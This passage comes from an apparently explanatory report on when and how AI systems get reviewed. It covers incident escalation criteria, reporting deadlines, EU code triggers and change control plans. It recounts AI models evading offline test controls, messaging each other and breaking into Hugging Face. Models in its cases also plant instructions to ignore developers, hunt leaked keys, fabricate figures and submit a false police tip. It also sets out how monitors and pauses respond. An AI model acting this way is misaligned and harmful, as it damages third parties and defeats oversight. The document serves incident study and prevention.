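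That example also supports the objection. If a three-month study is out of date when it ends, a six-month one will be more so. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that three to six months is a long time when a company releases models every two months. At that rate, three models could come out between reports. Mowshowitz later wrote that the August report's month-old coverage date would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like "quite a while". A company that cannot assess its models before replacing them could also release them more slowly, an option that people arguing for longer intervals tend to leave out.

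Another reason to separate the report from the release is to encourage candour. When a bad finding would delay a product, people have a motive to avoid making it. Williams and Freund describe this problem in Anthropic's old policy, under which a model that crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, saw an advantage in the fact that a Risk Report does not block anything. Mowshowitz agreed that this made honest reports more likely.

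A drawback of periodic reports is that a candid one may describe a danger the public already faces. Mowshowitz's main complaint about version 3.0 was that it had no gate before deployment, so Anthropic could just release a model. This is a good objection to replacing candidate and promotion reviews with periodic reports, but a weaker one to using both. Mowshowitz became less critical on realising that the reports supplemented system cards and the analyses of individual models.

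The August report is some evidence for the candour premise, because it contained the embarrassing disclosure about the filters as well as the lowered safety verdict. Mowshowitz called the initial scepticism about periodic reports wrong, because the company had revealed a lot that it did not have to. But readers cannot tell what the company left out, and even a completely honest report can include only what the company knows. The same commentary pointed to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to search its old records.

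Finally, the calendar works only if the separate analyses catch large advances between reports. Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly" more capable, and the policy gives no figure. Its baseline also moves. The company compares a new model with all those whose risks it has analysed in public, including in system cards. Suppose it releases five models in a row, each 8% better than the one before on some measure of ability. The fifth is 47% better than the model that preceded the series:

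1.08⁵ ≈ 1.47

Anthropic could reasonably decide that none of the five steps was significant, so no release would require a separate analysis. The next Risk Report should cover the combined change, but that could be months later.

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Version 3.0 dropped the compute trigger. A numerical trigger may come too late, since a small increase in computing power may bring a dangerous new ability, but a company can treat the number as a minimum requirement and still act sooner on its own judgement.

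Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework", because it sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses what to redact. Outside review can help, as when METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of the first Risk Report, but an outsider who comments on a finished report has no say in whether an earlier model deserved an analysis. Anthropic could partly fix this problem with little effort by publishing, for each release, a one-paragraph decision on whether the model was significantly more capable, with the supporting test results and the name of the person who decided. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has its own six-month rule, less depends on the date the developer chooses.

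## Incident review, after a harm or a near miss

Some events need a review before the next scheduled one. If a patient waits two hours because of a wrong rating, or a model gets onto the internet during a test that was supposed to be offline, someone has to find out why and decide what to change.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it, so the term includes near misses. The hospital would have had a near miss if the nurse had noticed that the blood pressure on the screen was hours old and moved the man up the queue. *Confirmed harm* requires evidence that the system contributed to someone's injury or loss. The man's heart attack does not qualify because he would have had it anyway, but lasting damage from the two-hour wait would if a cardiologist judged that earlier treatment would have prevented it.

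Definitions of an incident differ. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm but didn't. The OECD's AI monitor separates incidents from hazards. An automated note on one entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, 2026), classifies the event as an incident because the harm had already happened. The narrower definition may suit someone counting harms, but an organisation that wants to prevent them should use the wider one, because a near miss can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

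### From detection to a tested remedy

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, describes how the company handles incidents. A first report can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then triage the report, deciding whether it describes a safety incident, how severe the incident is and which teams need to know. Response teams contain the problem and investigate its root cause, scope and impact. After that, the company works on longer-term repairs and checks whether it has to report the incident to the authorities.

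Containment stops the harm from spreading, as when the hospital stopped using the triage software. It can also destroy evidence. An engineer who restarts a frozen data feed may erase the only record of when it froze, so responders should copy the logs and the system's state before repairing anything.

To find a cause, investigators have to look beyond the first person who made a mistake. If the hospital's review had stopped at the nurse's mistaken click, the remedy would have been more training, and the next nurse would have seen the same stale reading with no sign of its age.

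A review needs to establish an incident's scope as well as its cause. The hospital needs to know how many other patients the system rated while the feed was frozen, including those who came to no obvious harm. A first search can easily miss cases. Anthropic found three hacking incidents in a search of about 141,000 old transcripts that relied on an AI agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts with internet access. The company came across them in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

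That is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic had found the serious cases, although an Anthropic model did the reading. The outside review also had a side benefit, because assembling the files for it brought the fourth case to light before METR had examined anything.

After a repair, reviewers should recreate the conditions of the incident and see whether it happens again. The hospital can freeze the blood pressure feed on a test copy of the software and check that suggestions stop. OpenAI similarly tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. A replay cannot show how the safeguards would handle new kinds of misbehaviour, but a repair that fails a replay is clearly inadequate.

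OpenAI's framework describes no separate step for testing a repair. Under the framework, the company "may" hold a retrospective, if needed, to record lessons and deal with unfinished tasks. Making the retrospective optional is a mistake for severe incidents, because a busy team is most likely to forget the unfinished tasks.

### Eight criteria for escalation

*Escalating* an incident means passing it to people with more authority or to outside bodies. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They began with 27 possible considerations from AI regulation, incident databases, and older reporting systems in fields such as health, finance and aviation, and kept only those that affected the decision, had a precedent elsewhere, and could be assessed with the information likely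 to be available. They rejected intent, for example, because responders seldom know it in time and because countries have to report a dangerous outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

| Criterion | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did an AI system help cause the event? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this kind of event, such as military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or did the developer lose control? |
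| 4. Pattern | Does the event share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together. |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 out of 5)? |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containing it require several countries to work together? |
| 7. Irreversible harm across borders | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape expose a weakness that other systems or countries share? |

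The reviewer works down the list and reaches one of three results. *Escalate* means that countries need to coordinate, and *alert* means that they should share information or offer help. *Discard* means that no international response is needed, though the event may still have been terrible for the people involved.

Criterion 3 leads to escalation even if nobody has confirmed any harm. Gomez and colleagues justify this with three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. For example, a developer might see its model give someone real help with a biological weapon, but the developer cannot see what that person does next. If the rules required confirmed harm, the developer would have to wait for an attack. Similarly, the World Health Organization's rules require a country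 to report a single case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. Escalating before harm is confirmed will cause some false alarms, which is a good reason to keep the list of such events short.

To test the criteria, the researchers applied them to ten incidents. They asked whether each would have led to escalation, at which step and on what evidence, then changed some of the facts to see when the answer changed. The result was escalate for five incidents, alert for two and discard for three. A state-backed espionage campaign that used Claude Code was escalated directly at criterion 3. An exposed database at a platform for AI agents led to an alert as a near miss, because security researchers accessed it before anyone did much damage. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

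The results for two other incidents are less convincing. In one, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. In the other, users of several chatbots suffered psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues report that both incidents were severe enough to escalate once reviewers combined many small cases, as criterion 4 allows. They also report that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm on the written scale, which has no rule for adding up categories. The researchers therefore relied on their own judgement that the harm was severe. Most people would probably agree, but a different reviewer following the written scale could have discarded both incidents.

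The same people designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and they had no independent list of correct answers. The exercise is therefore better evidence of where such criteria fail than of how often they work.

Another problem is harm that has no beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues, citing OpenAI's figures, report that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, had risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. If that number counts as an incident, there is an incident every week, and reviewers will soon ignore it. The researchers suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. This would catch a sudden rise but not a level that was too high from the start, because the first measurements become the baseline. Operating reviewers should therefore decide whether the usual level is acceptable,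 and incident reviewers should explain sudden rises.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, chiefly an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were supposed to work offline, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls, exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of them were looking for a way to pass the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data there, and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

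| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, a model leaves the first message for others |
| Late May | A model reaches the internet, and an internal team notices both the messages and the internet access |
| 4–5 July | The models' activity causes an outage; OpenAI opens a security incident, repairs the affected service and later resumes testing |
| 8 July | Models are exchanging messages and reaching the internet again |
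| 10–12 July | Models obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the models' activity; it makes the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, notifies the company and discloses its involvement by 21 July |

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, but nearly eight weeks passed between the first unintended internet access, on 26 May, and the alert on 19 July. The victim had gone public before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

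The response on 5 July was an incident review that went wrong. The people in charge treated the event as an outage and closed the weaknesses they knew about. The repair also cleared the models' messages, but the team that had seen those messages in May had not managed to tell the people in charge about them. Within days the models found another way out. If a list of events requiring immediate escalation had included "a model reached the internet without permission", the May observation alone could have stopped the tests, six weeks before anyone broke into Hugging Face.

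OpenAI's investigation found several causes in the models' training and in the test. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and the models rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another. Some models also kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer, because they wrongly believed that the grader required more. A test with no acceptable way to stop seems to encourage this behaviour. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely.

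The company had also run the models without safeguards that it uses for customers. In a later test, the models were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Testers of dangerous abilities have good reason to switch off a model's refusals, but not its monitoring, which doesn't affect the score. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on the model. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

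OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That may be right, but investigators had used hindsight to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would perform in the next incident.

People still disagree about how much the models contributed to these incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of them. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both missing controls and models that had improved faster than expected. Repairing the controls would be enough if their weakness were the whole cause, but if training had also taught the models to look for ways out, they would keep looking after each repair. What happened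 between 5 and 8 July favours the view that training contributed, although stronger isolation might have held.

### Stopping work and starting again

OpenAI first halted the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also quarantined the weights of the model that had driven the attack.

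The response also included the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on the largest planned run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Astra's suspected hacking ability gave it another reason for caution. Reviewers should record which finding led to which remedy, so that people can later tell whether a safeguard can be removed once one of the problems has been solved.

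OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they cannot. A model could therefore continue the activity for an hour. That is much better than eight weeks, but a fast agent can do a lot in an hour, and OpenAI says it eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

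By 26 August, some research work was slowly resuming, and the rest needed further upgrades. The largest run was still on hold. OpenAI had set no date for restarting it and required more evidence from smaller runs that the safeguards worked and the models behaved well. Astra moved ahead sooner, and by September the company had judged its safeguards good enough for a release.

OpenAI also published a full technical report on 26 August, after working with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the incident. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour the same day. OpenAI said that month that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023 according to Constantin, to cover training as well as deployment. The revision was overdue, since the incident happened in a test, before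 any decision about release. In September, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for training runs.

### Rules for disclosing misalignment

The Hugging Face break-in was hard to keep secret because it had a victim. Many cases of misbehaviour have no victim, so a company can keep them to itself. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose such cases.

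Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff review it. As Fried and Sabin describe the process, reviewers put each case on one of three tracks. Cases that are ready for disclosure become public within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation become public within 12. Larger investigations, which will usually be complex cases involving other organisations, take longer. OpenAI may publish an early notice before it finishes investigating, but legal or security obligations can prevent it from giving details. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to make a case public can appeal to senior leaders.

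The framework favours disclosure even when nobody is sure how much a case matters. This is sensible because a strange action in training may look trivial until it happens on a larger scale. However, the framework's deadlines apply to the easier cases. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would probably go on the slow track, even though outsiders have the most reason to want news of the cases there. The final decision on an appeal also rests with people who have a stake in the company's reputation.

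OpenAI released six cases with the framework. In one, a version of Astra wrote instructions to ignore its developers into its summaries of its own work, and the company found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model that couldn't find some earnings data searched for other people's leaked access keys, then made up the figures. The earliest case took place in October 2025, but OpenAI said it had observed all six in the previous six months. If both dates are right, the company took at least four months to notice that case. A disclosure deadline that starts when an employee flags a case would not shorten that delay.

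### Claude on real websites

Anthropic had the same problem with slow detection. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes actions that Claude took on real websites while the company was testing it or using it internally. They fall into four groups:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
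- submitting a sensitive form that it should not have submitted
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request. It called the real-world impact minimal and rated the behaviour much less severe than the four hacking incidents it had disclosed earlier.

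More details of one case soon became public. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

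"Minimal" is probably a fair description of the damage, but the event deserves more concern than that word suggests. A believable false tip could send detectives after an innocent person or take time away from a real lead, and from Anthropic's point of view it was luck that this one went to spam. An incident review should record both the harm that occurred and the harm that could easily have followed. By that standard, the tip was a near miss for a murder investigation, even though the model had completed the action.

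The delay was the more serious failure. For two months the police had no way of knowing that a machine had written the tip, and if they had acted on it, Anthropic could not have warned them. The company could have noticed sooner with an automatic check on any form a model submits to an outside website during a test. Such submissions should be rare enough for a person to look at each one the same day.

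Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This contained the whole class of problem, including cases the company had not found, but an agent may behave differently on an imitation website than on a real one. A suspension like this should have a written condition for ending it, such as a test in which the new monitoring catches every planted violation. Without one, a team that needs live data will eventually ask for repeated exceptions.

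Anthropic published the investigation separately from its system cards and Risk Reports, as part of an effort to report on model behaviour more often. This is better than waiting up to six months for the next Risk Report, but the company chooses when to publish.

### Legal deadlines

Some incidents must go to the authorities, and the time allowed ranges from one day to 15.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline for the first report |
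|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed it and make the most capable models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
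| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

Only some of these deadlines are in force. California's have applied since 1 January 2026, while New York's start on 1 January 2027. The EU has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the code explains how a company can meet that duty. Article 73 depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those rules until as late as December 2027 for most uses. A European hospital's triage software might therefore have no reporting deadline under the Act yet, though medical device rules could impose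 one.

The starting point of each deadline can matter more than its length. Under the EU code, the period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it the next day, well within five days. But one of its teams had known since late May that a model was reaching the internet. A company should decide in advance whose knowledge counts as the company's, because otherwise slow internal reporting can delay the start of every deadline.

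The definitions also leave out many incidents. Gomez and colleagues point out that most of the triggers in California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act require harm to have occurred. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 people could fall below both thresholds. The EU Act, by contrast, is vague, referring to "serious harm to a person's health" without giving developers a way to measure it. The EU's rules for banks' computer failures are easier to apply because they set thresholds such as 10% of users affected or more than 24 hours of disruption.

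The false police tip would probably not have triggered any of the four deadlines, because it caused no serious harm and involved no major breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* identifies the same gap in the case of AI agents that filled a disused wiki with posts. Reports under the EU code also go to the authorities rather than the public. Voluntary disclosure is therefore the main way outsiders learn about misbehaviour that has not yet hurt anyone.

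### When a safeguard blocks the action

Suppose an AI agent at the hospital tries to email patients' records to an outside address, and a filter stops it. The engineers might say that nothing happened and the safeguard worked, while a privacy officer might say that the agent tried to leak medical records and that the hospital should treat the attempt as an incident.

Reviewers should first check that the filter stopped the action. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, warns that an alert can show a successful block without confirming that the work stopped or that earlier actions were reversed. If the agent had sent two records before the filter caught the third, the hospital has a confirmed privacy breach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard for its test environments that leaves less doubt, because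 it blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

If the block did work, the hospital should ask what would have happened without it. If a second filter on the mail server would have caught the message anyway, staff can log the attempt and leave it for the next operating review. If only the block kept the records from reaching a stranger, the attempt was a near miss and deserves an incident review, because one safeguard had to make up for whatever else had failed. The same applies if the block worked by chance, for instance because the attachment was too large.

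Repeated blocks are also a warning, even when each one looks routine. If a filter catches 95% of such attempts, about five others probably got through for every 100 it blocked. The hospital should look for them. It should also find out why the agent keeps trying, because a shared cause would make the blocks a single incident under Gomez and colleagues' fourth criterion.

SB 53 can require a frontier developer to report an incident within 15 days even if a safeguard stopped the model before it caused any harm. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

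## What triggers a review

A *trigger* is a date, event or measurement that makes a review due. The heart attack patient's two-hour wait triggered an incident review at the hospital, but most triggers are more routine, such as a developer replacing a model, a nearby clinic closing, or six months passing. Someone then has to decide which type of review to hold and how much of the earlier work to repeat.

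| Trigger | Example at the hospital | Review it calls for | How far back the work goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Six months have passed since the last review | Operating review | To the last review, with a check that older test results still apply |
| A change to the system | The developer replaces the model or rewrites the prompt | Candidate review, or a design review if the software would gain new powers | To the earliest decision that relied on the part that changed |
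| A change in its use or surroundings | Patients arrive from a clinic that closed | Operating review, or a promotion review before a new ward starts using it | To the approval of that use, with new tests on the new patients |
| A measurement that crosses a limit | The share of sepsis cases caught falls below the agreed minimum | Operating review | To the last time reviewers had good evidence that the figure was acceptable |
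| A new risk class | A law or policy adds a category of harm | Operating review of systems in use and candidate review of new versions, once tests exist | To every approved system that could cause the harm |
| A harm or near miss | A patient waits too long because of a wrong rating | Incident review | To the cause, and to everyone else the same fault affected |

A contract renewal counts as a date. The separate risk analyses that Anthropic publishes between its Risk Reports respond to changes in its models.

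Reviewers should go back to the earliest decision whose reasons no longer hold. If the developer replaces the triage model, the hospital still has the same reasons for wanting suggestions about urgency, so a candidate review is enough. If the new version would reorder the queue by itself, the hospital needs a new design review.

The timing of a review depends on whether the organisation chose the change that triggered it. The organisation can review a new prompt before any nurse sees the results. But when a clinic closes and new patients arrive, the software is already rating them by the time anyone notices, so reviewers must decide straight away whether to keep it running while they test it.

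Repeating every test after every edit is impractical, so most rules require a review only after a *material change*, one large enough to undermine the grounds on which reviewers approved the system. To apply that definition, an organisation needs a record of those grounds. If the hospital recorded only that the software "performed well", staff could argue at length about whether the clinic's closure was material. They could settle the question easily if the hospital had recorded that few of the test patients used an interpreter.

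### The EU code for general-purpose models

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out when a company must reassess a model that poses *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act, and the European Commission could enforce the Act's duties for these models from 2 August 2026.

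A company that signs must run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. It chooses these points itself and must justify them. They could be dates, amounts of computing power used in training, or moments when more people or new tools gain access to the model. The evaluations can be automated, and a worrying result should lead to a broader or deeper assessment.

A full assessment takes much longer. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and testing methods, and it usually requires independent outside evaluators. The company must complete one before it puts the model on the market. It needs another if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". The code gives these examples:

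- A condition has arisen that the company had named in advance as one that would defeat its justification.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools and computing power have changed materially.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- Better tests or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

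The last example is easy to overlook because neither the model nor its surroundings need to have changed. A developer that learns a better way to draw out a model's abilities has reason to doubt its earlier reassuring results. The fourth means that other companies' accidents can also trigger a review. After the Hugging Face break-in, any developer with a similar model had reason to review its own assessment.

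The company can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still hold. If it chose to change the model, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. For other causes, the code allows "a reasonable amount of time" after the company learns of them. Since 20 business days is about a month, a company that releases a version every few weeks has a strong incentive to call its changes immaterial. Someone outside the team that wants the release should decide whether a change is material.

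The code also has a calendar rule. A company must give the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed since the last report.
- The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
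- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every risk the company has identified.

The exception for an unchanged model is too generous, because the model's users and surroundings can still change. Those changes can require a full assessment, but only once the company notices them. Companies could reasonably object that writing a long report on an unchanged model takes safety staff away from better work. A short check of misuse reports and new integrations would address most of that objection.

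To use the exception for similarly safe models, a company must show that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm, or know of any difference that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must either have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025.

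If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. That is a long time if, for example, researchers have shown that the reference model can help with cyberattacks after all. The newer model's approval relied on the same mistake, so the company should at least run a lighter evaluation within days.

### How OpenAI adopts the code

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows these rules closely but often uses softer wording.

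| Subject | EU code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Give the AI Office an updated report unless an exception applies | Decide whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |
| Exception for a coming successor | The company will put it on the market in less than a month | OpenAI plans to release it in less than a month |
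| Lighter evaluations | At appropriate trigger points throughout the model's life | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them at such points |
| New uses | Any material change in use or integration | For example, a use or an integration into OpenAI's systems that materially increases risk |

The most important difference is that OpenAI's version omits the word "propensities". The April 2025 ChatGPT update made the model flatter people more, which changed what it tended to do rather than what it could do. After a similar change, a company could not use the code's exception for an unchanged model, but it might be able to use OpenAI's. The word "plans" is also a problem because releases can be delayed. If a successor arrives four months late, the old model could go ten months without an updated report, unless OpenAI reconsiders the exception when the release date changes.

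These differences may matter less in practice than on paper. The framework is a public summary of a longer document, and OpenAI accepts that it must comply with the code itself. The framework names the release of an updated model as a possible trigger point for lighter evaluations, along with any reason to think a model's risks have materially changed. OpenAI could remove the doubt by replacing "may from time to time" with "will".

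### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The code covers models. The EU AI Act uses the term *substantial modification* for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Schnurr (2026) analyses this term in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The Act treats the modified system as a new one, which needs its own conformity assessment. Schnurr cites general EU product guidance under which the provider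 need not repeat tests on anything the change did not affect. If a customer makes the modification, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys software to rank outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover them, but smaller changes are harder to judge.

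| Change | Reason to count it | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the software for all its advertised jobs | It affects more people, in jobs that need other skills | It still ranks outside applicants |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | The data are of the same kind |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Different people get interviews | The vendor supplied these settings, and nobody touched the code |
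| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Accuracy changes significantly | The first assessment may have planned for it |

Schnurr leaves these cases open and recommends that the Commission, which was preparing guidelines in June 2026, publish examples of changes that do and do not trigger a review, as EU guidance on medical software already does. Until then, it would be sensible to rerun the original tests after each such change, because even routine retraining could make the software rank older applicants lower for no good reason.

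Providers can also make later reviews less likely by describing the system broadly in the first assessment. The description "ranks job applicants" allows many more changes without a new review than "ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs". The broader description is fair only if the provider tested the software on the wider range of jobs.

General-purpose tools often have no such assessment to compare with. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a chatbot has clearly given it a high-risk purpose, but the case is less clear if staff rank applicants by hand and use the chatbot to summarise their CVs. The *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), a guide for police, courts, prisons and community organisations from the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, describes a similar gap. Staff adopt chatbots informally, suppliers update them often, and no single purchase triggers a review.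 The council recommends a policy on staff use. An employer could also schedule regular checks, such as asking every department twice a year what it uses chatbots for.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which became law in July 2026, postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under certain EU safety laws and need outside assessment.

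Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Their providers can keep selling new copies without extra certification as long as the design stays the same. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

This gives companies a reason to leave old designs alone. In 2031, a retailer could still be using ranking software from 2026 that nobody had assessed under the Act, while a competitor that fixed its software's bias might have had to pay for a full assessment. A deadline for everyone, like the one for public authorities, would remove that incentive.

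### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, can authorise planned updates in advance. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

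A plan for the triage software might allow the developer to retrain the model every three months on new visits to the same hospitals. It could require each new version to catch at least 90% of sepsis cases in a locked test set and to lose no more than two percentage points in any age group. The developer could not deploy a version that failed. The plan would not let the developer extend the software to children, whose symptoms and normal vital signs differ.

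Under such a plan, the regulator does its review earlier, and the developer still holds a candidate review for each version. This is safe only if the plan's limits are specific, because a plan to "improve performance through retraining" would allow almost any change.

The EU Act has a similar exemption for systems that keep learning while in use. Schnurr explains that a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it and documented it.

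Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery. A second system, from another vendor, monitors them on the ward afterwards and uses the risk score to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its software under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients.

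Suppose a patient who would have scored as high-risk now scores as medium-risk. The ward system will wait for a larger change in heart rate before it alerts a nurse, and the alert may come too late. This can happen even though nobody has changed the ward system. The first vendor's plan is unlikely to cover this, since the vendor may not know the ward system exists. The hospital knows about both systems, so it should treat notice of an update to one as a trigger for testing the other.

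### Ten small losses

Small losses from approved updates can also add up. Suppose the triage software catches 90% of sepsis cases and the hospital requires a review whenever an update loses at least one percentage point. If the developer releases ten updates that each lose half a point, the software will catch only 85% of cases, and none of the updates will have triggered a review.

| After update | Cases caught | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the last reviewed version | Loss since first approval |
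|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 89.0% | 0.5 | 1.0 (review due) | 1.0 |
| 3 | 88.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 88.0% | 0.5 | 1.0 (review due) | 2.0 |
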